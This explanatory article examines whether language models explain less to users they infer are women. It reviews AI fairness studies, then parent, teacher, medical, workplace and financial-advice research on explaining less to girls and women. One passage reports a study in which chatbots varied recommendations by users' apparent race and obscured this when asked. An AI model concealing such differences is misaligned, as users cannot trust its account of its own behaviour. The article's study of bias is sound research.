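# Do language models give less substantive explanations to users they infer are women?

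## What the question asks

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often have some evidence of whether a user is a woman. This evidence, called a gender cue, may be a first name kept from an earlier conversation, a remark about a husband, a way of phrasing things or, in spoken chat, a voice. A cue is explicit if the user states their gender ("I am a woman") and implicit if it only suggests the user's gender. Researchers want to know whether such cues change a model's explanations so that a woman learns less than a man who asks the same question.

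Suppose a user asks why the current in a circuit leads the voltage. Here is the first of two answers invented to illustrate the question: "The circuit has a capacitor. A capacitor's voltage depends on the charge it holds, so current has to flow in before the voltage can rise. In symbols, i = C dv/dt. For a sine wave, the current is largest when the voltage crosses zero, because the voltage is changing fastest then, and the current is zero when the voltage peaks. That puts the current a quarter of a cycle ahead. Resistance in series makes the lead smaller."

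The other reads: "Great question, and don't worry, phase confuses almost everyone at first! In some circuits the current and the voltage are simply out of step, and the current gets there a little earlier. You're doing really well, and it will click with practice."

Everything in the friendly answer is true, but it only restates the question. It wouldn't help a user predict what would happen if they swapped the capacitor for a coil.

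### What counts as a substantive explanation

A substantive explanation gives the mechanism, reasons, specifics and correct terms the question calls for, whatever its length or tone. Vasil and Lombrozo (2022), in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, define a mechanism as a sequence of finer causal steps between a cause and its effect. In the capacitor answer, charge flows in and the voltage rises as a result. Their example comes from nineteenth-century Vienna, where the physician Ignaz Semmelweis saw about 10 percent of mothers die of fever in one maternity clinic and under 4 percent in another. People knew which clinic was more dangerous, but they didn't know what to change until they learned that doctors carried matter from autopsies on their hands. Across five experiments with 1,730 participants, Vasil and Lombrozo found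 that a spelled-out mechanism tended to affect ratings of an explanation more than ratings of the bare claim that one thing causes another. Mechanisms also helped people generalize to distant cases more than correlations did.

The phrase "the question calls for" matters because not every question needs a mechanism in its answer. Someone asking for a proof needs reasons, and someone asking for a dose needs a number. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 13,400 "why" questions, separates mechanistic explanations (a plant sheds pollen because the tips of its anthers dry out) from functional ones (it does so in order to reproduce). It also counts an explanation as informative only if it introduces something new to the reader and connects it to what the reader already knows, so an answer can fail because it is too hard or because it says too little.

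Length is a poor measure of substance. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports that two of its authors annotated 500 answers from ten models and classed about 18 percent of the content as irrelevant and another 5.2 percent as conversational padding. Longer answers still tend to get better ratings. When models graded medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in one set of questions. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since longer answers can include more. But people also tend to favour longer explanations, sometimes without good reason. In experiments described in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people without advanced training preferred explanations of behaviour that included neuroscience, even when it was irrelevant to the logic.

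Reading difficulty is separate from substance, and a simpler text can explain more. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, compared news articles with versions that professional editors had rewritten for children. The editors had added material as well as cutting it. Where an original article only mentioned arteries in mummies, the easier version added, "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body." Srikanth and Li confirmed about 1,300 such additions. So a lower grade level, which is a readability score based on sentence and word length, does not by itself show that a user got a worse explanation. In models, though, reading level and substance do rise together slightly. When Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4 write for readers with elementary, high-school and graduate education, the share of mechanistic explanations rose from 55 percent for the lowest level to 64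 percent for the highest.

A kind sentence before an equation doesn't make the explanation less substantive, but a pleasant answer can be mistaken for an explanation. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children mostly judged a voice assistant's explanations good even when they were circular, while their judgments of a teacher's circular explanations were no better than chance. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an answer was substantive.

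### Why two users get different answers

Many differences between the replies women and men get are due to chance. A chatbot draws each reply at random from a range of likely ones, so the same person can send the same words twice and get different answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how ChatGPT responds to users' names, uses the example of a request for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, then in a quarter of comparisons a woman will get education projects and a man engineering projects, which looks like stereotyping. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The difference between the two rates is zero, which is correct because the name had no effect.

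A model may also adapt to what the user has said or shown. A person who mentions being a second-year electronics student should get the derivative, and a person who asks what voltage is probably should not. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect their users over time, examined only this kind of adaptation. The study instructed the model to use only what participants had stated and not to speculate further, and it lists the effects of inferred attributes as an important gap.

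Models also echo the style of the text they receive, as *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that, in a large collection of real conversations, models adjusted to users more than users adjusted to models. A chatty request may therefore get a chatty reply even if the model has inferred nothing about who wrote it.

Finally, the model may change its answer because of something it inferred about the user and was not asked to use, which is called implicit personalization. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, so the answer is brown, while "colour" would suggest a black and white ball. In the case of gender, the model would infer that the user is a woman and leave out the derivative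 for that reason.

Such associations can come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and absorbs the patterns in it. In post-training, developers then use example answers and rewards to shape how the model responds to requests. Eloundou and colleagues give a small example of the change. Before the reward-based part of post-training, GPT-4o-mini responded to "What is 44:4" by discussing adults and infants for a user named Melissa, and chromosomes for one named Anthony. The finished model answered 11 for both. The researchers caution that nobody can draw conclusions from one or two responses.

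The question is whether language models explain less to women because of assumptions based on gender. Explanations can also differ for other reasons. Random differences even out over many users, adapting to the knowledge a user states is what a good teacher does, and a model that echoes a user's writing style would do the same for a man who wrote the same way. An assumption based on gender, however, leads a model to treat two people differently even when they asked for the same thing and showed the same knowledge. This falls under what Eloundou and colleagues call first-person fairness, meaning fairness toward the person using the chatbot, as opposed to people the chatbot helps to judge, such as job applicants.

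### Why the guess is hard to isolate

The standard tool is the counterfactual pair: two requests that are identical except for the gender cue, whose answers a researcher then compares. Jin and colleagues put the logic in formal terms. Let $S$ be the meaning of the request, $B$ the background the model infers and $Y$ the answer. The model personalizes if, with $S$ fixed,

$$P(Y \mid do(B = \text{woman})) \neq P(Y \mid do(B = \text{man})),$$

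where "do" means that the researcher sets $B$ instead of merely observing it. Locating $B$ inside a large model and setting it there was beyond the interpretability methods of 2024, in their judgement, so they changed the text instead, rewriting each request in another group's style while keeping its meaning.

Changing a stored name isolates the effect of inferred gender fairly cleanly, but rewriting a prompt in a different style does not, because the model might echo the new style. Jin and colleagues' diagram includes one route to the answer through meaning and one through the user's inferred background, but none directly from style, so an echo would be mistaken for an effect of the inferred background.

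In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real workplace requests in two ways, one with hedges, tag questions, "we" and words like "lovely", which studies find more often in women's writing, and one without. The replies differed. On their measures, the complexity of the request explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the complexity of the reply, so the model was not only echoing the request's complexity. It may also have been guessing the user's gender, but this result doesn't show that it was. When they also had GPT-4 sign the requests with a typical man's or woman's name, the name had virtually no effect, which weakens the case that the model was reacting to gender itself. A name in a signature may be a weak cue, or the model may have been responding to an informal style that many men also use.

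A woman may get a less substantive answer because the model infers her gender or because it reacts to features of her writing, such as hedges. The distinction matters for the remedy, because hiding users' names would do nothing about a reaction to hedges. It also limits what experiments on this question can prove. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) point out in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* that such studies show how a system responds to a feature of language, which is not the same as how it responds to a social group. Names have the same problem, since they suggest age, race and religion as well as gender.

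The size of any difference matters as much as its cause. The usual measure is the effect size $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If answers to men averaged 300 words and answers to women 280, with a standard deviation of 100, $d$ would be 0.2. A randomly chosen answer to a man would then be longer than a randomly chosen answer to a woman about 56% of the time, assuming lengths follow a bell curve. If $d$ were 0.8, it would be longer about 71% of the time. No individual user could notice an effect of 0.2, and detecting it takes many comparisons. Vasil and Lombrozo, who planned their experiments to detect effects of that size, needed nearly 500 participants for each of the first two. So if a study of a few dozen pairs finds no difference, that is weak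 evidence that none exists.

### When gender is relevant to an answer

A model is right to answer women and men differently when a correct and complete answer to the same question depends on the user's gender. For example, the recommended daily intake of iron in the United States is 18 milligrams for women aged 19 to 50 and 8 for men, so a single figure for everyone would be wrong for some users. The correct answer to the circuit question, like a proof in calculus, doesn't depend on the user's gender.

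Research on fairness has mostly ignored cases like the iron one, where groups should get different answers. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 assume groups should always be treated the same. Their own suite has 16,000 questions, and in half of them the right answer distinguishes between groups, as with the American military draft, which applies only to men. They score separately whether a model recognizes real differences and whether it avoids inventing others. They also separate questions of fact from questions of value. This distinction is useful for advice on careers or money, where people can agree on how men's and women's circumstances differ on average but disagree about whether an adviser should act on those differences.

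In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) take a stricter position. For models that listen to speech, they accept tailoring by gender only when the user has explicitly requested it. One test of whether a model can do this uses health questions whose answers depend on biological sex. They note that other benchmarks reward a model for tailoring its answer to the speaker's gender unasked, so the same behaviour can pass one evaluation and fail another.

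Even for iron, gender is only a rough guide to how much a person needs. The recommendation is higher for women because of menstruation, and after 50 it falls to 8 milligrams, the same as for men. A model that does not know the user's situation can give both figures and explain the difference instead of guessing.

### Should a model guess what a user needs?

There is a case for personalization, since a uniform answer suits some readers badly. In Joshi and colleagues' study, people judged GPT-4's explanations to fit the intended level of education only about half the time, even though the model had been given the level. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) states that the company wants ChatGPT to tailor responses to users' preferences, without harmful bias. Eloundou and colleagues go further and grant that one can argue for using demographic information in some contexts, on the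 ground that it raises the expected benefit to the user.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of that argument. Suppose equal numbers of men and women ask about the circuit, and 60 percent of the men but 45 percent of the women can follow a derivative. A model that gives everyone the derivative chooses the wrong level for 47.5 percent of users. A model that picks the likelier level for each gender gives the derivative to every man and no woman, and chooses the wrong level for 42.5 percent. Using gender improves accuracy by five percentage points, but it turns a 15-point gap in who can follow the derivative into a 100-point gap in who receives it. The 45 percent of women who could have followed the derivative never see it.

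Models also seem to guess less accurately about people who don't fit a stereotype. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could work out users' preferences from past conversations. They were right 48.9 percent of the time when the preference matched a common stereotype and 33.0 percent when it ran against one. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), the chance that a personalized answer to a request for advice would omit a useful item varied with user attributes, including gender.

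Users can ask for less mathematics when an explanation has too much, but it is hard for them to notice when an equation has been left out. Asking the model may not reveal the omission. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied race, not gender, and found that chatbots recommended different universities and neighbourhoods depending on the user's apparent race, and that their answers obscured this when users asked about it.

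People disagree about whether systems should adapt to inferred gender. Lucy and colleagues asked Americans how a system that suggests replies to messages should behave, and 39.3 percent of those who considered names thought it should never infer gender from one. Others wanted replies to adapt, and respondents were more willing to accept a system that adapted to a person's style than to a name. Jin and colleagues propose judging each use by whether it benefits the user, whether it breaks any law, and whether people have been informed and agree. They judge it unethical to vary educational help with a user's inferred social and economic background. For the circuit question, a model can avoid the choice by giving both the plain sentence about charge and the equation, so the reader can take what she can use.

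## Whether parents and teachers explain less to girls

Researchers who study whether girls get fewer explanations than boys often start from one set of recordings made in a museum. In *Parents Explain More Often to Boys Than to Girls*, Crowley, Callanan and colleagues (2001) reported that parents using science exhibits with their children were about three times as likely to explain something to a boy as to a girl. Later researchers have found smaller gaps, gaps in only some activities, no gap, and occasionally a gap in favour of girls.

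### The museum study

The researchers set up video cameras and wireless microphones at 18 interactive exhibits in a California children's museum and recorded families on 26 days over two and a half years. More than 90 percent of the parents they approached agreed to take part. The children wore stickers showing their age, and the researchers otherwise left the families alone. Each recording ran from when a child began to use an exhibit until the child left it. The researchers excluded groups in which boys and girls used an exhibit together, and a few other cases, which left 185 interactions with boys and 113 with girls, each from a different family. The youngest child in each family was between one and eight.

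A parent's remark counted as an explanation if it stated a cause, connected what the child saw to a general principle, or drew an analogy, even in a few words. One example, from a hand-cranked generator, was "When you turn that fast, it makes more electricity." "Put your hands on those sensors" counted as a direction, and "There's the crankshaft!" counted as talk about evidence. The percentages below are the share of interactions in which a parent used each kind of talk at least once.

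| Parents' talk | With boys | With girls |
|---|---|---|
| Any explanation | 29% | 9% |
| Explanation of a cause | 22% | 4% |
| Explanation by general principle | 3% | 5% |
| Explanation by analogy | 6% | 3% |
| Directions for using the exhibit | 66% | 60% |
| Talk about visible or other evidence | 66% | 57% |

Almost all of the gap is in how often parents explained causes. They told girls what to do and what to look at nearly as often as they told boys, and those differences are small enough to be chance. Boys and girls behaved alike. Nearly all used the exhibits (96 percent of boys and 99 percent of girls), and they usually reached them before their parents did. The gap in explanations was widest when a father was alone with the child, but it also appeared with mothers and was already present among children aged one to three.

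Boys might have got more explanations because they asked for them. Crowley and colleagues checked this by looking at what happened just before a parent's first explanation. In the preceding ten seconds, 8 percent of the boys and 6 percent of the girls had asked any kind of question. In the preceding minute, 15 percent of the boys and 13 percent of the girls had. So most of these explanations came unprompted. But the check leaves out the families in which nobody explained anything, where a difference in questions would matter most. Also, so few girls heard an explanation that their percentages must rest on one or two children.

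Most boys and girls heard no explanation, and the small number of girls who did also makes the size of the gap uncertain. The percentages and the reported test statistic imply that boys heard an explanation in about 53 interactions and girls in about 10. Those counts give a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.7 to 6. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but "three times" is a rough figure. If five more girls had heard an explanation, the ratio would have been closer to two.

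Children chose their own exhibits, and Crowley and colleagues report no adjustment for the choice. If boys spent more of their time at the generator and girls at exhibits with less machinery, parents could have explained more to boys without treating boys and girls differently. A counterfactual pair, in which only the child's gender differed, would settle the point, but researchers can't create one with real families. The recordings also come only from families who chose to spend a day at one museum, and they typically cover less than two minutes of each visit. Parents who said nothing at an exhibit may have explained it later.

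### Later studies of parents

In *Parent-Child Conversations About Science*, Tenenbaum and Leaper (2003) assigned the activities instead of letting families choose them. Tenenbaum had also worked on the museum study. The researchers visited 52 children aged 10 to 14 at home, half of them girls, and filmed each child once with the mother and once with the father. Every pair did a biology task, a physics task and a computer game, and discussed a social dilemma. In one version of the physics task, the family floated a needle on water, then added a drop of soap to make it sink. The researchers counted causal explanations, conceptual questions ("Why did the needle sink?") and scientific terms such as "surface tension", and combined the counts into one measure of "cognitively demanding" speech.

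Of the eight comparisons between sons and daughters, one for each parent in each task, only the one for fathers in the physics task showed a significant difference. Fathers averaged 8.0 instances of demanding speech with sons and 4.3 with daughters, an effect size of roughly 0.56. Mothers averaged more in physics with daughters (5.9) than with sons (3.2), although that difference could be due to chance. Each child did a physics task with both parents, so the two averages can be added. Fathers in this sample explained less to daughters, but daughters heard nearly as much demanding speech from both parents combined, about 10.2 instances compared with 11.3 for sons.

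Parents' beliefs about sons and daughters differed more consistently than their talk did. On a seven-point scale, parents of sons rated their child's interest in science at 6.1 on average, and parents of daughters at 5.0. Parents also thought science was harder for daughters, though teachers reported almost identical grades for girls and boys. Boys rated their own interest higher than girls did, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Tenenbaum and Leaper tested whether fathers explained less physics to daughters because they thought daughters were less interested. The results were in the expected direction but did not meet their criteria for concluding that this belief explained the gap. The amount of demanding speech the children used didn't account for the gap either. The researchers did not measure how well children responded to being taught, so girls and boys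 may have differed in that.

The stereotypically male tasks did not all produce a gap either. Parents talked to sons and daughters in much the same way during the computer game. The researchers had taught each parent the game beforehand, and they suspect that parents relied on the script they had just heard. If so, giving adults something specific to explain may be one way to get them to explain it equally to girls and boys.

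A more recent study suggests that the difference in how parents talk to boys and girls depends on both the family and the toy. For *Family science capital moderates gender differences in parent–child scientific conversation*, Leech (2024) recorded 70 American parents, 62 of them mothers, playing at home with a four- or five-year-old. Each pair spent five minutes with a balance scale and five with a kit for building electrical circuits. Leech counted words from a list of terms used in scientific reasoning and had coders check each one in context. After adjustment for how much the parents and children talked, parents used an estimated 21.6 such words per activity with boys and 17.5 with girls. The effect size based on the unadjusted averages is about 0.35. Parents used about the same number of other words with boys and girls, and the children's own use of science words was also about the same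 for both.

The gap varied by task and by parent. Girls heard about a third fewer science words than boys with the circuit kit, but with the balance scale the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap also depended on parents' science capital, Leech's term for a combination of how much science they know, whether they see themselves as science people, and how often they talk about science with others. Parents one standard deviation below average used about 39 percent fewer science words with girls than with boys, while parents one standard deviation above average used the same number with both.

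One possible explanation is that parents who are comfortable with science don't rely on a stereotype to judge which child will enjoy it. Another is that electricity seems more like a boy's subject than weighing plastic bears does. But every family did the circuit activity straight after the scale, so tiredness or the order of the activities could have contributed. Counting science words is also only a rough measure of explanation. A parent who asks "Are the sides even now?" is counted as using a science word, "even", without explaining anything.

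Leech's results also don't fit well with the idea that fathers are the main source of the difference. Nearly all the parents in that study were mothers, and they used fewer science words with girls when using the circuit kit, whereas the mothers in Tenenbaum and Leaper's physics task tended to favour girls. The children's ages, the tasks and the measures differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little support to any simple rule about mothers and fathers.

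Other results are just as mixed. Leech lists five studies in which parents used less science-related language with girls, including the museum study and one that recorded families playing with magnets. In another study, of play with science and engineering toys, parents of girls concentrated more on reading the instructions, while parents of boys spent more time on the concepts. But Leech also cites four studies that found no significant difference by gender, at least one of them set in museums, and one in which parents used more science language with girls. These counts are a poor guide to the average size of any gap, partly because a striking difference is easier to publish.

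Education may account for some of the disagreement. In *Science Conversations during Family Book Reading with Girls and Boys*, Shirefley, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) compared families from two cultural communities. According to Leech, the European American parents talked more about science with boys than with girls, but only if the parents had no four-year college degree. This fits Leech's finding on science capital, but it fits less well with Tenenbaum and Leaper's study, where fathers' average education was a university degree and they still favoured sons in physics.

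The answer also depends on what kind of help researchers count. Short-Meyerson, Sandrin and Jimenez-Silva (2024), in *Informal Elementary Science*, describe earlier work in which two of them watched parents solve hands-on science problems with children in second and fourth grade. Parents asked girls more questions and gave boys more encouragement, though they didn't encourage either much. In the 2024 study of 153 children aged 8 to 12, parents' help and encouragement varied with gender and ethnicity after the researchers controlled for income and education.

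*Everyday Science and Gendered Practices in Latine Families of Young Children*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports on interviews with 77 women caring for young children in a low-income community in New York City. Families of girls reported more everyday science practices than families of boys, mainly ones that involved talking, such as asking questions. Interviews record what people remember and choose to mention, so they can't establish how often parents or other carers explained things. Still, the finding suggests that American families differ from one another, which matters because most of the evidence for a gap in favour of boys comes from the United States.

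The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the museum paper's title. Some parents explain less to girls in some activities, most clearly those involving machines, physics and electricity. The evidence doesn't support the claim that parents generally explain less to daughters. When researchers checked, they didn't find that the children's own questions or science talk produced the gap. That makes it more plausible that the gap comes from adults' assumptions, but doesn't prove it.

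### Teachers

Classroom researchers have mostly measured attention and questions, which are easier to record than explanations. According to Crowley and colleagues, older work, including a 1988 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Kelly, described teachers as more likely to encourage boys than girls to ask questions, connect ideas and explain. They add that teachers' bias may not be the only cause. A 1998 study by Altermatt, Jovanovic and Perry suggested that teachers ask boys more questions at least partly because boys volunteer more often.

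*Exploring How Teachers' Scientific Questions Differ by Child Gender* (Kumar, Haber and Corriveau, 2024) shows that the measured gap between boys and girls depends heavily on what the number of questions is divided by. The researchers analysed 16 hours of video from the science table and block area of one preschool classroom, with six teachers and 20 children. Teachers asked 277 scientific questions that the researchers could assign to a boy or a girl. Most were factual ("What kind of water does the crab need?"), and 38 were causal ("Why do you need lights?"). Boys received 71 percent of the factual questions and 82 percent of the causal ones.

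The gap is large mainly because more of the children in the two areas were boys, not because teachers were biased towards them. The researchers worked out how long each child spent in those areas and how many questions each one received. Boys received 170 questions in 990 minutes and girls 62 in 394 minutes, or 0.17 questions a minute for boys and 0.16 for girls.

Causal questions are the closest to explanation, but Kumar and colleagues did not report a separate rate for them. Girls accounted for about 28 percent of the recorded time, so at equal rates they would have received about 11 of the 38 causal questions. They received about 7. With numbers this small, a shortfall of four could easily be chance, but a real difference of that size would also be hard to detect in a single classroom.

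Equal rates are good evidence that these teachers weren't favouring boys over the girls beside them. But a girl who seldom goes to the science table still hears fewer questions about science over a year. The remedy is to change how teachers talk if the problem is the rate, or to bring more girls to the table if the problem is the yearly total. A teacher's question also differs from an explanation because it asks the child to do the explaining. That may be better teaching, but it doesn't tell the child about a mechanism they don't already know.

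### What a missing explanation costs

A gap in parents' passing remarks matters mainly if those remarks affect what children understand. Fender and Crowley (2007), in *How parent explanation changes what children learn from everyday scientific thinking*, tested whether they do with a zoetrope, a drum with slots in its side and a strip of pictures inside. When the drum spins, a horse seen through the slots appears to run. A child can understand the zoetrope procedurally, as a thing that spins, or conceptually, as a way of making pictures move.

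In the first of two studies, families used the zoetrope at a museum. Children whose parents explained something were later more likely to match the zoetrope with other animation devices, such as a flipbook, than with a carousel. But those parents chose to explain, so they may have differed from other parents in many ways.

The second study removed that difficulty. Fender and Crowley randomly assigned 48 children aged five to eight to one of two scripted sessions with an experimenter. The sessions were identical except that one included three short explanations. In the longest, the experimenter told the child that each picture differs a little from the next and that the brain puts them together, and compared the result to television and cartoons. Before and after the session, children chose, in three rounds, which of three objects was most like the zoetrope.

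Of the 24 children who heard the explanations, 12 finished by choosing animation devices in most rounds, compared with 2 of the 24 who didn't hear them. Most of the benefit went to older children who had made at least one such choice beforehand. All seven of those who heard the explanations ended up favouring animation. Among children who initially showed no sign of the idea, 4 of 13 came to favour it with the explanations and 1 of 18 without. So the explanations introduced the concept to a few children but more often strengthened an idea that a child already partly had.

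The children who heard the explanations did not learn much more than the others about how the device works. Seventy-five percent of them correctly picked the missing picture in a sequence, against 67 percent of the others, and 50 percent correctly answered whether a zoetrope needs slots, against 46 percent. Neither difference was significant, even though the script had described both the changing pictures and the slots. The script had also likened the zoetrope to "little movies", and one of the objects in the matching test was a videotape of *The Lion King*, so some children may have been repeating a comparison they had just heard. The first study is somewhat reassuring on this point, because the children who had heard other explanations still made more animation choices when Fender and Crowley left out the six children whose parents had used words like "cartoon" or "movie".

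The experiment shows that a few sentences can change what a child takes an experience to be about. Fender and Crowley suggest that many such sentences add up over a childhood, but that is harder to establish. In the magnet study that Leech cites, the share of parents' talk that concerned science predicted how well their children understood science texts, even after the researchers accounted for the mothers' education and the children's own science talk. But parents who talk about science during a magnet activity probably also do so at dinner and in the car, so the correlation can't separate the effect of those conversations from the effect of the rest of the children's home life.

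## Whether doctors, managers and advisers explain less to women

Adults can ask a doctor or an adviser about whatever they weren't told, which few of the children in the museum recordings did. In medicine, women have on average received more information than men, and patients' questions seem to account for much of the difference. Studies of feedback and financial advice have found women worse off in some situations, but these studies measured praise, grades and recommended investments rather than explanation itself. On technical forums, researchers have mostly studied the people who answer questions rather than those who ask them.

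### Doctors

Roter (1991), in *The influence of patient characteristics on communication*, reviewed studies published up to 1990 in which researchers observed or recorded medical visits. Some found no difference between men and women, but none found that doctors gave women less information. In the largest study, by Waitzkin, doctors gave more information to women than to men, and more often restated technical explanations in plainer words for women. They also tended to answer women's questions at the same technical level as the questions.

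To combine the studies, Roter converted each result to a $Z$ score, which measures how far the result lies from what chance would produce on average, and pooled the scores from $k$ studies:

$$Z_{\text{combined}} = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2 + \dots + Z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The combined score in favour of women was 2.56 for the amount of information doctors gave and 3.62 for the total amount of talk. Chance alone would produce the first result about one time in a hundred. These scores show how strong the evidence is, not how large the difference is, which could be one extra sentence per visit or several minutes' worth.

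Women seem to have received more information mainly because they asked more questions. Wallen and colleagues analysed 336 tape-recorded interactions from the same data as Waitzkin's study. According to Roter, they found that women asked more questions overall, and more after the doctor had explained something. Pendleton and Bochner reached a similar conclusion from English consultations. They also found that doctors volunteered more explanations to patients of higher social class, and suggested that doctors saw other patients as less interested. Volunteered explanations are a better test of a doctor's assumptions than the total amount of information given, because a patient can make up for a doctor who offers little by asking enough questions. Doctors could therefore have volunteered less to women even if they gave women more information in total.

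A later study, *Patient gender and physician practice style* (2007), prevented women and men from choosing different doctors by randomly assigning 315 women and 194 men to 105 primary care doctors. It videotaped their first visits, which were about equally long for women and men. Women's visits included more discussion of the results of treatment and more preventive care, but less physical examination and less talk about tobacco and alcohol. The study controlled for health, pain, depression, education and income, but women and men may still have come with different complaints, so some of these differences may have been appropriate.

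*Physician gender effects in medical communication*, a meta-analysis, found no difference between men and women doctors in the amount or quality of biomedical information they gave, although visits with women doctors lasted about two minutes longer.

A doctor can say a lot to a patient without taking her symptoms seriously. *Response of physicians to medical complaints in men and women* (Armitage, Schneiderman and Bass, 1979) examined the medical charts of 52 married couples for five common complaints, including chest pain, headache and fatigue. Doctors had investigated the husbands' complaints significantly more extensively than the wives'. Comparing spouses is sensible because couples usually share a home and an income.

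A larger study did not reproduce the result. *Responses of Male and Female Physicians to Medical Complaints* (Greer, Dickerson and colleagues, 1986) covered 100 couples and found no significant difference in the extent or content of the workups. Schneiderman and Bass worked on both studies. The second had younger doctors, some of them women, and older patients, so it wasn't an exact repeat. Doctors may also have changed between the studies, or the difference among the first 52 couples may have been partly due to chance.

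More recent evidence suggests that a doctor can communicate well with a woman and still interpret her symptoms differently from a man's. In *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students*, students interviewed men and women trained to act as patients, then presented the case. The students' communication received higher ratings when the patient was a woman. But they reported anxiety and fatigue in 49.1 percent of presentations about women and 24.0 percent of those about men. They also described weight loss, a possible sign of serious disease, less often for women (65.5 percent against 82.0 percent), though that difference could be due to chance.

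In interviews for *Disparities in patient-resident physician communication and counseling*, health workers described junior doctors who explained a woman's treatment to the man who had come with her rather than to her. The junior doctors said they treated men and women alike. Interviews can't show how common the practice is, but a researcher who only counted explanations per visit would miss it.

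Doctors can also use printed material so that their explanations depend less on their own judgement of the patient. Wyatt, Branda and colleagues (2014), in *Genders of patients and clinicians and their effect on shared decision making*, pooled 775 encounters from seven trials of decision aids. A typical aid was a sheet showing the patient's own risk of a heart attack with and without a drug. The aids' effects on patients' comfort with their decision, their satisfaction and how far the doctor involved them were about the same for every combination of doctor's and patient's gender. The effect on whether patients later did what they had decided to do may have differed. With an aid, the share who did so was 16 percentage points lower when a man was treating a woman and 8 points higher when a woman was treating a man. This result was borderline, and it was one of several the researchers tested.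 The trials compared visits with and without an aid, so they don't show whether doctors explain equally to women and men when they have no aid.

### Managers and reviewers

At work, the most useful explanation is often criticism that covers what is wrong with a piece of work, why it matters and how to fix it. Feedback withholding means leaving out criticism that would help a person improve, often while adding praise.

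*Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020) is a news report on two experiments by the psychologists Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas. In one, participants read about an underperforming employee whose manager had either given truthful feedback or told white lies to be kind, and guessed the employee's gender. When the manager had told white lies, they overwhelmingly guessed that the employee was a woman. According to HRM Online's *Women receive 'kinder' feedback at work (and it's hurting their careers)*, those who guessed a woman also thought she was less confident. This experiment shows what people expect managers to do, which may differ from what managers do.

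In the other experiment, which measured behaviour, 68 university students graded written work without knowing the writers' gender, then gave feedback directly to a man and a woman they believed had written it. They raised their original grades for the woman's work and gave her more positive comments. The quality of the writing can't explain the increase, because the students' own blind grades served as the baseline. But the sample was small and made up of students rather than managers. The extra praise also doesn't prove that they left out criticism, although students who raised a grade at least understated how weak the work was.

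Music reviews show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. According to Washington State University, Sheppard and colleagues analysed three years of album reviews in *Rolling Stone* and found that reviewers devoted more words to praise when the artist was a woman, even for albums with the same star rating. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback* puts the difference at about 10 percent. Critics write to help readers decide what to listen to, not to help the artist improve, so this is only loosely comparable to a manager's appraisal.

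Reviewers sometimes give women kinder feedback, but the reasons are less clear. One explanation is that they worry about seeming prejudiced. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Managers are Kinder to Women in Workplace Reviews* attributes managers' kinder reviews to a stereotype that women are warmer. Neither explanation requires the reviewer to think the woman is less able, although lower expectations of her could also make a reviewer easier to impress. In each case, she gets less of the information she needs to improve.

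The psychologist Stewart-Williams points out in a newsletter that these findings seem to contradict the common view that women face harsher judgement at work. But a manager can praise a woman's report to her face and still give the next important project to someone else. According to INSEAD Knowledge, inflated feedback can itself keep women from getting important assignments, raises and promotions. The experiment with students and the study of album reviews can't test that, because neither followed anyone's career.

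### Financial advisers

The best evidence about financial advice comes from an audit, in which researchers send trained people to pose as customers. *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) analyses 463 visits that men and women made to 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong in 2018 and 2019. They all said they wanted to invest for retirement, asked which products to buy, and had the same sum and time horizon. Each followed a script to appear confident or unconfident, willing or unwilling to take risks, and likely or unlikely to stay in Hong Kong.

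They counted advice as poor if it was to buy only individual risky securities, such as shares in one or two companies, or only local securities. Holding so few shares exposes a client to the misfortunes of those companies without any higher expected return than a broad fund would offer, and holding only local securities ties the client's savings to one economy.

| Share of visits with poor advice | Men | Women |
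|---|---|---|
| Financial planners: only individual risky securities | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| Financial planners: only local securities | 24.3% | 44.7% |
| Securities firms: only individual risky securities | 39.3% | 42.6% |
| Securities firms: only local securities | 36.1% | 43.1% |

At securities firms, which earn most of their money from commissions on trades, both men and women often got poor advice, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Financial planners, who sell a wider range of products, gave men much better advice than securities firms did, but their advice to women was about as poor as that of securities firms.

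Only 75 of the visits were to planners. The percentages correspond to 5 of 37 men and 14 of 38 women being told to buy only individual risky securities. The 95 percent confidence interval for this gap of 23 percentage points is about 4 to 42. The men and women also differed in ways an adviser might notice. The women were older and less educated on average, and all of them were married, compared with about two-thirds of the men. Adjusting for age, education, wealth and trading experience increased the gap to 29 points, but the researchers didn't adjust for marriage.

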